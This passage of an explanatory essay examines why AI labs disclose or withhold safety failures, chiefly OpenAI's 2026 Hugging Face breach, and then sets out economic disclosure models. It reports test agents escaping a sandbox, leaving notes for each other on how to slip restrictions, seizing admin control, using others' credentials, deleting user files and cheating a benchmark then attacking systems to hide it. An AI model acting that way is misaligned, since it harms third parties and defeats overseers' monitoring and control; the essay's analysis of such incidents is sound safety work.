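# What pushes frontier AI labs to disclose or withhold their own safety failures

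## What is a safety failure at an AI lab, and who can find out about it?

A safety failure at an AI lab is an event in which the lab's model, safeguards or staff procedures failed in a way that caused harm or could have. The lab usually learns of the event first and has wide freedom to decide what to tell others. The most important companies here are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI.

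Labs increasingly run their models as agents, which take actions on computers as well as answering in text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents as AI systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world", and gives shopping online and developing software as examples. An agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, because it can delete a file or log in to somebody's server. Labs therefore often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, some with internet access switched off.

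A misalignment incident occurs when a model does something its developers and users did not intend. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, includes both ignoring instructions and taking actions that the developer never authorised and would not have wanted. The public mostly learns about such behaviour from system cards and incident reports. A lab releases a system card, which Google calls a model card, with a model to describe its tests, risks and known faults. An incident report covers one failure, its causes and the remedies, and a lab may publish it or give it to an authority.

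### Four kinds of failure

Some failures harm the users of a released product. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor that draws on press reports. Users can notice a missing database without the lab's help, but a single user can't tell how many others it has happened to. The lab is much better placed to find out.

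When a lab finds a fault in testing, outsiders see no sign of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, while evaluating its Astra model, found that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. This matters because labs read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Outside researchers can look for such faults once a model is on sale, but many models are never sold, and only staff and people the lab invites can examine those.

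An agent may also act on systems that belong to someone else, in which case the owner may notice. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. But owners can miss an intrusion. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. The two it managed to reach had detected nothing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Third parties sometimes find the traces instead. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts how researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective came across roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, an episode that OpenAI had not made public.

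The last kind is a breakdown in the lab's own procedures. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, which it tries to avoid so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring (reported in Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*). A customer using one of those models would have had no way of knowing. Breakdowns that involve contractors are harder to keep secret. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and shared that access with colleagues.

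One event can be several kinds of safety failure at once, and the lab usually describes it first. Anthropic's three incidents began in testing and reached other people's systems. Anthropic attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing contractor that left internet access open. It judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but conceded that the line between the two is not sharp. That judgment may well be right, but it is also the more convenient one for Anthropic, because it sells the model.

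### The steps of disclosure

Staff see a failure first and tell company leaders. The leaders can then tell the affected organisation (notification), an authority, an outside evaluator and the public (public disclosure). Labs don't always follow this order, and they can stop at any point.

A lab may stay silent about a safety failure without deciding to withhold it, because its leaders don't understand what happened or because nobody was looking. In late May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what that activity meant or how far it went. Forlini reports that, of four incidents from June that OpenAI published in October, the company had not known about three until August or September.

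*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI wrote down in September 2026 for these first two steps. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and they will generally be for complex cases that involve third parties, so the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake are likely to take the longest to reach the public. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish an incident can appeal to senior leadership.

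Labs can notify affected organisations within days. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, had identified all three incidents by the next day, wrote to the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. OpenAI took longer after one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent gained access on 18 June, OpenAI found out about two months later, in mid-August, and it told the government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch. OpenAI chose to wait those last three to four weeks, and has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

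A lab can report a safety failure to an authority without anyone else finding out. For example, under the European Union's code of practice for AI, reports of serious incidents go to regulators and not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Outside evaluators examine a lab's models or incidents. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. In May 2026 it published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, drawing on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The public record is uneven: of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public material,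 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A lab that writes more down will appear in more of the entries, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave most. METR published two further incidents without naming a company, apparently because companies supplied them on condition of anonymity.

 Those companies were open with the evaluator and silent, under their own names, with everyone else.

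Disclosure is similarly uneven between other steps. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal incident, but the government told the public. Labs also choose when to disclose failures and how much detail to include. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and one entry did not name the government website involved. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript from its three incidents and withheld the others.

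### Two cases from 2025

Before 2026, disclosure depended largely on companies' promises. Google, OpenAI and other companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models, and labs made similar pledges through the G7 later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two episodes from the spring of 2025 show how differently a lab could behave under these pledges.

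On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Users noticed almost at once, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the next day. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention any warning before launch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the statement "relatively thin" and added that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

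The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and went much further. Training scores a model's answers and shifts the model towards those that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main score that kept flattery in check. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, a decision it now called "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly. Willison compared the result to "a good outage postmortem", the kind of report engineers write after a service goes down.

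Anyone with the app could see the flattery, but no user could have discovered that OpenAI had overruled its testers, and the admission made the company look worse. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have written about any of this without the complaints and press interest.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier, on 25 March. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), reports benchmark scores at length but contains nothing about safety testing. Paying subscribers could use the model that day, but Google did not publish a model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with the company's pledges in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the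 launch.

Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until the full release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called the charge of broken promises "inaccurate" and said a detailed technical report would follow once the model was fully available. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google called the model experimental, then a preview. Sixty British lawmakers later signed a letter asking the company to treat the day the public gets access as the release date, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

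By 9 May, Google had added tests for dangerous capabilities to its card. In one test, which measured help with cyberattacks, the model had reached an alert threshold. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, and it reported that the model had not reached that level. Still, the result was a warning sign that people using Gemini in March could not have found for themselves.

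In the same April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", so the difference wasn't simply that OpenAI was open and Google closed. A better explanation, though two cases can't establish it, is that OpenAI explained a failure its users had already seen, while the missing reports concerned test results that nobody outside the labs could see.

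### Reasons labs give for withholding

Outsiders can seldom check a lab's reasons for holding something back, since checking would often require the missing information. The usual ones are these:

- The facts are unfinished: when OpenAI (2026) first confirmed its part in the Hugging Face breach, it published preliminary findings and left further details until its own open investigation, meaning one still under way, was complete.
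- Publication could weaken security, because attackers can use the details of a software flaw until its maker has fixed it.
- Privacy is at stake when a record exposes a victim, which is why Anthropic kept back most of its transcripts.
- Trade secrets could reach competitors, and the Seoul pledge has an exception for "sensitive commercial information" where the damage would be out of proportion to the benefit to society.
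- Lawyers may advise waiting, and OpenAI's September procedure allows legal obligations to delay the publication of details.
- No common standard exists, as OpenAI argued when it explained its silence about the German wiki in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced.

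## What did OpenAI say about the Hugging Face breach, and when?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July, one day after it worked out that its agents were responsible, but took another five weeks to publish a full account. The warnings its staff had seen before the breach were among the last things it disclosed.

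### What the agents did

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that it used only internally. The research model drove most of the intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

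Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left each other messages on a software service inside OpenAI's network, got onto the internet and used other people's login credentials to get into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

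### The two timelines

The table compares what people inside OpenAI saw with what the public knew at the time. The middle column is based on OpenAI's own account, a technical report written after the event.

| Date (2026) | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Nothing |
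| 4–7 July | The software service fails. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and restart the tests | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices that agents are breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affects its data | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | No change |
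| 21 July | OpenAI's own investigation continues | OpenAI names its models as the culprits |
| 28–29 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI adds details about the models and other affected accounts |
| 5 August | The investigation continues | OpenAI describes events from May onwards, including the July outage |
| 26 August | OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents | OpenAI discloses the late-May observation and the June alert |

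### Warnings before the breach

Agents began leaving notes for each other on 12 May, when one asked for a missing file. By 26 May they had found a way to access the internet, and an internal team noticed them around that time. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what the team did after noticing them.

By then, agents had already been active on Hugging Face. On 13 and 26 May they used login credentials that users had left exposed, and on 26 May they also created a repository. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the breach that Hugging Face later announced. It doesn't say when its staff found out about that activity.

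The alert on 27 June was more specific. A monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network, and staff traced the scan to ExploitGym. By OpenAI's account, they also linked it to agents using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could go on, and the agents got into Hugging Face two weeks later.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

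OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, which is odd because its responders had come across the board eight days earlier. The most likely explanation is that nobody told the leaders, although OpenAI has not said so.

### Hugging Face goes first

The public first heard of the breach from Hugging Face, the victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that "an autonomous AI agent system" carried out from start to finish. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the agents used, but said it could have been a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or a freely available model with no restrictions.

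Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The announcement does not mention this suspicion.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, but only as a worried customer. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged unusual account activity inside its own network, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch so that Hugging Face could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,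 called this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

OpenAI went public the day after Hugging Face did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had not said which model was responsible, whereas OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI also disclosed that it had reduced the models' safeguards for a test, and said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions.

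The post gave no date for the attack. It also left out the 4 July outage and the administrator-level compromise that staff found the next day, though OpenAI's security staff had dealt with both only two weeks earlier. The sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" was misleading. It is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the break-in at Hugging Face by itself. The post did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

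### Who asked for more

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met journalists on 23 July and put off their questions because the company was still investigating. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by the next day several well-informed people were asking for more details.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. She also wanted labs in general to be more open about how they use AI internally. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether its goals had diverged from those of the agents working under it. The chief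 scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

OpenAI answered on the same day that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. It gave no date.

On 24 July, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusion until well after it was over. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries the Reuters reporting, adds that an agent had earlier left notes telling other agents how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

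The story's main claims held up. OpenAI's later accounts confirm that it realised only after Hugging Face's announcement, and that agents had been passing each other notes of this kind. A single source's claim to Reuters that monitoring systems had become disconnected in some earlier tests remains unconfirmed, and nothing in OpenAI's August report clearly matches it. OpenAI's general denial made it harder for readers to judge a story that was mostly right, and the company has still not identified the errors.

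On 25 July, Delangue called for "radical transparency". According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI posted on X that it recognised there were "a lot of questions and speculative details" and repeated that its review was under way, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

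### The updates of 28 and 29 July

Hugging Face again published before OpenAI did. On 27 July it released a 23-page technical timeline that gave exact dates for the attack and described some 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. OpenAI contributed to that document and a day later added seven bullet points to its own post of 21 July. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two disclosures in the title *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Willison (2026) called Hugging Face's document "extremely detailed" and noted that OpenAI still had to explain how the agents had left the sandbox.

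The bullet points contained new information. OpenAI named Artifactory, a package store, as the software in which the agents had found a previously unknown flaw. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the breach, and a few more accounts during other tests. It did not name the services. Reuters had reported the same day that one of them was Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had got into a Modal customer's application, not Modal itself.

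OpenAI also corrected its description of the second model. It had called the model "pre-release", which suggested that it would soon be on sale, but now described it as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The August report makes both statements look narrower. OpenAI found another version from the prototype's model family still in use and shut it down on 29 July, a day after the update. On 19 July, a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software service. That model had no part in the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI didn't intend to release it, so the July statement was accurate. But readers did not learn until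 26 August whether the problem reached beyond the prototype.

In a short second update on 29 July, OpenAI said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it to check its findings, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish the results themselves. Redwood's chief scientist had posted his list of open questions less than a week before.

### The Black Hat talk

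OpenAI gave its first long account of the breach on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The speakers were Eric Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer there. Companies usually publish a blog post or written report after a security incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the conference organisers had asked OpenAI to speak. A video of the talk went online on 6 August.

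In the talk, OpenAI began its account in May instead of July. It now described the first notes between agents, their first unauthorised use of the internet and the outage on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem after the outage. The speakers also explained how the company had learned that it was responsible, and said it was slowing research to improve security.

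Willison's timeline, built from the video, shows agents misbehaving from 8 May onwards but no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed before the outage. Anyone who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's staff first encountered the problem on 4 July.

The talk didn't satisfy Delangue either. He told Forlini that he had personally asked OpenAI for the agents' traces with sensitive details removed. He also called analysing agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and said he didn't know why frontier labs weren't doing it.

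### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter blog post on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their separate investigation. The most damaging new details were the observation in late May and the alert on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. The report also revealed that on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, such as passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool.

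In the blog post, OpenAI conceded that it had not been monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, as Delangue had guessed. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to catch this type of behaviour. Even so, it means that OpenAI thinks it could have caught the breach.

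The August documents also corrected earlier versions of events:

- **The motive.** In July, OpenAI said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The August blog post explains that most agents already had the answers by cheating. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. METR and Redwood reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.
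- **The message board.** After the Black Hat talk, Axios reported that OpenAI had cleared the board in early July, which implies that staff knew what it was. According to the August blog post, the board disappeared as a side effect of rebuilding the software service.
- **The number of models.** Brockman had told Fortune in July that OpenAI had "mentioned two of them", which left room for more. The technical report counts two in the Hugging Face intrusion.

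OpenAI assessed its own response in two documents that day. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". Only the blog post's wording admits a failing, so it is the better guide to what OpenAI was willing to concede. The wording may differ because two people drafted the documents, or because of legal caution, since outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response and Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week. Public information doesn't show which explanation is right.

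### What the August report left out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's and found it notably less technical. Some of the gaps matter more than others:

- OpenAI did not publish the prompt, the instructions that its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a lab can change, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's wording encouraged the agents to go further. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about this.
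- It did not release the raw logs that Schulman and Delangue had asked for. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, but the public got only some twenty short excerpts in the blog post and a single note in the technical report. Full logs could expose Hugging Face's private data, which is a good reason for redaction but a weaker one for publishing almost nothing.
- It described two of the four outside accounts that it had mentioned in July, and gave one of the services only as "Organization 1". It said nothing more about the other two, which the agents had merely read.
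- It left most of the human decisions unexplained. Readers don't learn who was on call on 27 June, why those staff let the test continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI said that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so this part of its own open investigation went on after the report came out.

Some of the July questions got answers. The two models had used the same message board, which largely answers Redwood's question about collusion. The excerpts are also relevant to Schulman's question about how the agents justified themselves. In one, an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal of finding a solution. A few other agents refused to take part.

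### Did OpenAI not know, or did it know and stay silent?

The evidence is strong that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. On 17 July, it was asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, which had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, told Reuters that the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. His statement fits OpenAI's account if the 17 July message was an ordinary customer query. Once OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

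OpenAI knew from 5 July that its agents had taken control of part of its internal network. As far as the record shows, it told the software's maker and nobody else outside the company. It would be a mistake to infer much from that silence, because few companies would announce an incident that seemed confined to their own systems, and OpenAI believed it had solved the problem.

OpenAI's silence after its admission on 21 July is harder to excuse. The 5 July incident now bore directly on how the agents had reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own security staff had handled it, but the public didn't hear of it until 5 August. The late-May observation and the June alert didn't become public until 26 August, 36 days after the admission. OpenAI hasn't said when its investigators found those two warnings. It may have had them by late July and held them back for a month, or found them in mid-August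 and published them quickly.

It is also unclear how far up the company the warnings went. OpenAI's statement about what leaders did not know covers only those responsible for incident detection and response, and only in early July. It does not address what research managers or senior executives had heard.

No one outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have disclosed the breach if Hugging Face had not done so first. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring, and the credentials that staff found the next day would probably have led them to Hugging Face anyway. But a separate burst of activity inside OpenAI's network set off that alert, almost a week after the agents' intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Without that activity, OpenAI might have continued to think that its only connection to the breach was as a Hugging Face customer.

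## Why would a company publish bad news that outsiders cannot see?

A company may publish bad news about itself because its customers would otherwise assume something worse. Economists developed this argument for ordinary products in the early 1980s and found that, under strict conditions, nearly every seller would reveal everything. Sellers don't do this in practice, and later economists built models to explain why. These models are useful for studying AI labs because they predict how bad a safety record has to be before a lab keeps quiet about it.

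### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a shop that sells boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he promises "at least six" apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven in the box he could have promised seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

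The same reasoning applies to a lab. Suppose its safety record is worth between 0 and 100 to its customers, with all values equally likely. The lab knows its record, customers know that it does, and publishing costs nothing.

Suppose labs' safety records are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every lab stays silent, customers value each one at the average, 50. Every lab above 50 will therefore publish its record, since a lab at 80, for example, loses 30 by staying silent. Customers can now tell that the silent labs lie between 0 and 50, so they value those labs at 25, which gives labs between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. Customers' valuation of the silent labs keeps halving until only a lab with a record of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It explains why labs publish bad news as well as good. A lab with a poor record of 30 publishes it because customers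 would otherwise assume the record was somewhere between 0 and 30 and value the lab at 15.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he holds about a product, but can't misreport any. Buyers suspect that whatever he conceals is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. Unravelling doesn't require rival sellers either. Grossman showed that it applies to a monopolist whose customers deal with him only once.

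Such buyers also see through statements that are true but vague. In July, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. A reader who followed Grossman's rule would have correctly assumed that the team had not caught the break-in itself.

Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it adds nothing to a law against lying. He also thought a broad disclosure law could do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits publish so much that buyers can't find the facts that matter. But he told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", since the result fails once disclosure is costly.

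Milgrom pointed out another weakness in his model, which assumes that buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". That is much harder than checking any single fact. For example, people outside OpenAI can count the incidents on its disclosure page but cannot confirm that the list is complete.

In a second version of his model, buyers can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. By that logic, a reader of Google's six-page safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro should have assumed that the result of any missing test was no better than the worst result in the report.

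### When outsiders can't tell whether a lab knows anything

Revealing some information reduces what a company will earn, for example by helping competitors. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also hold back information that would affect only their company's share price. One of his answers was that a manager may have nothing to report and no way to prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. They argued that companies disclose only part of what they know because investors who hear nothing can't tell whether a manager has no information or is hiding it.

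The math here applies the general version from Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, to the lab with a record between 0 and 100. Suppose the lab knows its record with probability q. It has to stay silent if it doesn't know its record, and otherwise publishes if the record is above some threshold T.

Customers who hear nothing face a mixture of labs:

- With probability 1 − q, the lab is ignorant. Its record is worth 50 on average.
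- With probability q × T/100, the lab knows that its record is below T and is hiding it. Its record is worth T/2 on average.

The value of silence is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × T/100]

A lab exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this value has to equal T. Writing t for T/100 and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

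q t² + 2(1 − q) t − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution gives the threshold:

T = 100 × (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

For q = 0.5, the square root is about 0.707, so T is 100 × 0.207/0.5, or about 41. For q = 0.9, the square root is about 0.316, so T is 100 × 0.216/0.9, or about 24. If customers think a lab monitors its models better, its record has to be worse before the lab can hide it.

| Chance that a lab knows its record (q) | Labs that know stay silent below | Share of all labs that hide a bad record | Share of silent labs that are hiding one |
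|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

The third column shows the share of labs that conceal something. This share rises at first as monitoring improves from a low level, because more labs discover bad records and this outweighs the effect of the lower threshold. It peaks at a quarter, when q is 0.75, and then falls. A modest improvement in monitoring across the industry could therefore bring more concealment, although it would also bring more disclosure.

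How much a lab can hide depends on customers' estimate of q, the chance that the lab knows its own record. If a lab secretly improves its monitoring while customers still think it has an even chance of knowing, it can keep hiding every record below 41. Labs therefore have a reason to understate how well they can monitor their systems. OpenAI's August admission of gaps in its monitoring makes it more plausible that its earlier silence reflected ignorance, but anyone who accepts that its monitoring has since improved should be more suspicious of future silence.

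News from one company can also change what customers believe about the others. After Citibank reported how many of its loans to developing countries had gone bad, other banks made similar announcements (Dye and Sridharan, 1995, *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*). Something similar may have happened in July 2026. Anthropic started to review its own test runs two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, and published three incidents a week later. The timing fits this explanation, but the problems with OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic good reason to check its own, whatever customers thought.

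Jung and Kwon also considered what happens when investors learn bad news on their own. If investors then fear something worse than the truth, a company that had kept quiet may publish what it knows. But publishing reveals that it had been hiding the information, so a lab in that position has to choose whether to damage its reputation for safety or for candour.

### When disclosure costs something

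Even a lab that everyone knows is well informed may stay silent if publishing is expensive. Verrecchia added this cost to the theory in 1983. Smith explains that it can represent the expense of producing and verifying the information, or a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when competitors learn from what it publishes. For an AI lab, that would include the loss from revealing trade secrets it might otherwise redact.

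Suppose again that every lab knows its record, but disclosure now has a cost c, measured on the same scale as the record. Labs with records below some threshold T stay silent. A lab exactly at T gets T − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, customers know only that its record lies between 0 and T, and they value it at T/2. The lab is indifferent when T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. Labs below 20 therefore stay silent if the cost is 10, and labs below 60 stay silent if it is 30. Once the cost reaches 50, no lab publishes, because even a perfect lab would get no more than the 50 it gets by staying silent.

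With a cost of 10, customers value silent labs at 10, which is correct on average. But neither they nor anyone else learns what went wrong at any of those labs, so other labs can't use the details to avoid the same failures.

Disclosure also leaves the labs poorer as a group. In the same example, four-fifths of them lose 10 by publishing, so the average lab ends up with 42 instead of 50. Smith notes that a company would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Society might still gain, since part of what a company loses by disclosing may be useful knowledge for somebody else.

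Together, the two obstacles raise the threshold for publishing more than either does alone. If customers think a lab has a 90% chance of knowing its record, and publishing costs 10, the threshold is about 35. It would be 24 with only the uncertainty and 20 with only the cost.

The cost of disclosure can also fall with time. *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of university slides by Zhu, makes this point about late company reports. If the cost drops from 20 to 5, the threshold drops from 40 to 10, and a lab with a record of 25 that at first kept quiet will now disclose it. This fits the labs' argument about unpatched software flaws, which is a good reason to delay publication but a poor one never to publish.

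Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, which is that it assumes disclosure costs every company the same. That is unrealistic for labs, because an account of a serious intrusion probably needs more lawyers, checking and redaction than an account of a chatbot that flattered its users. Disclosing the worst failures may therefore cost the most as well as bring the smallest rewards.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage looking

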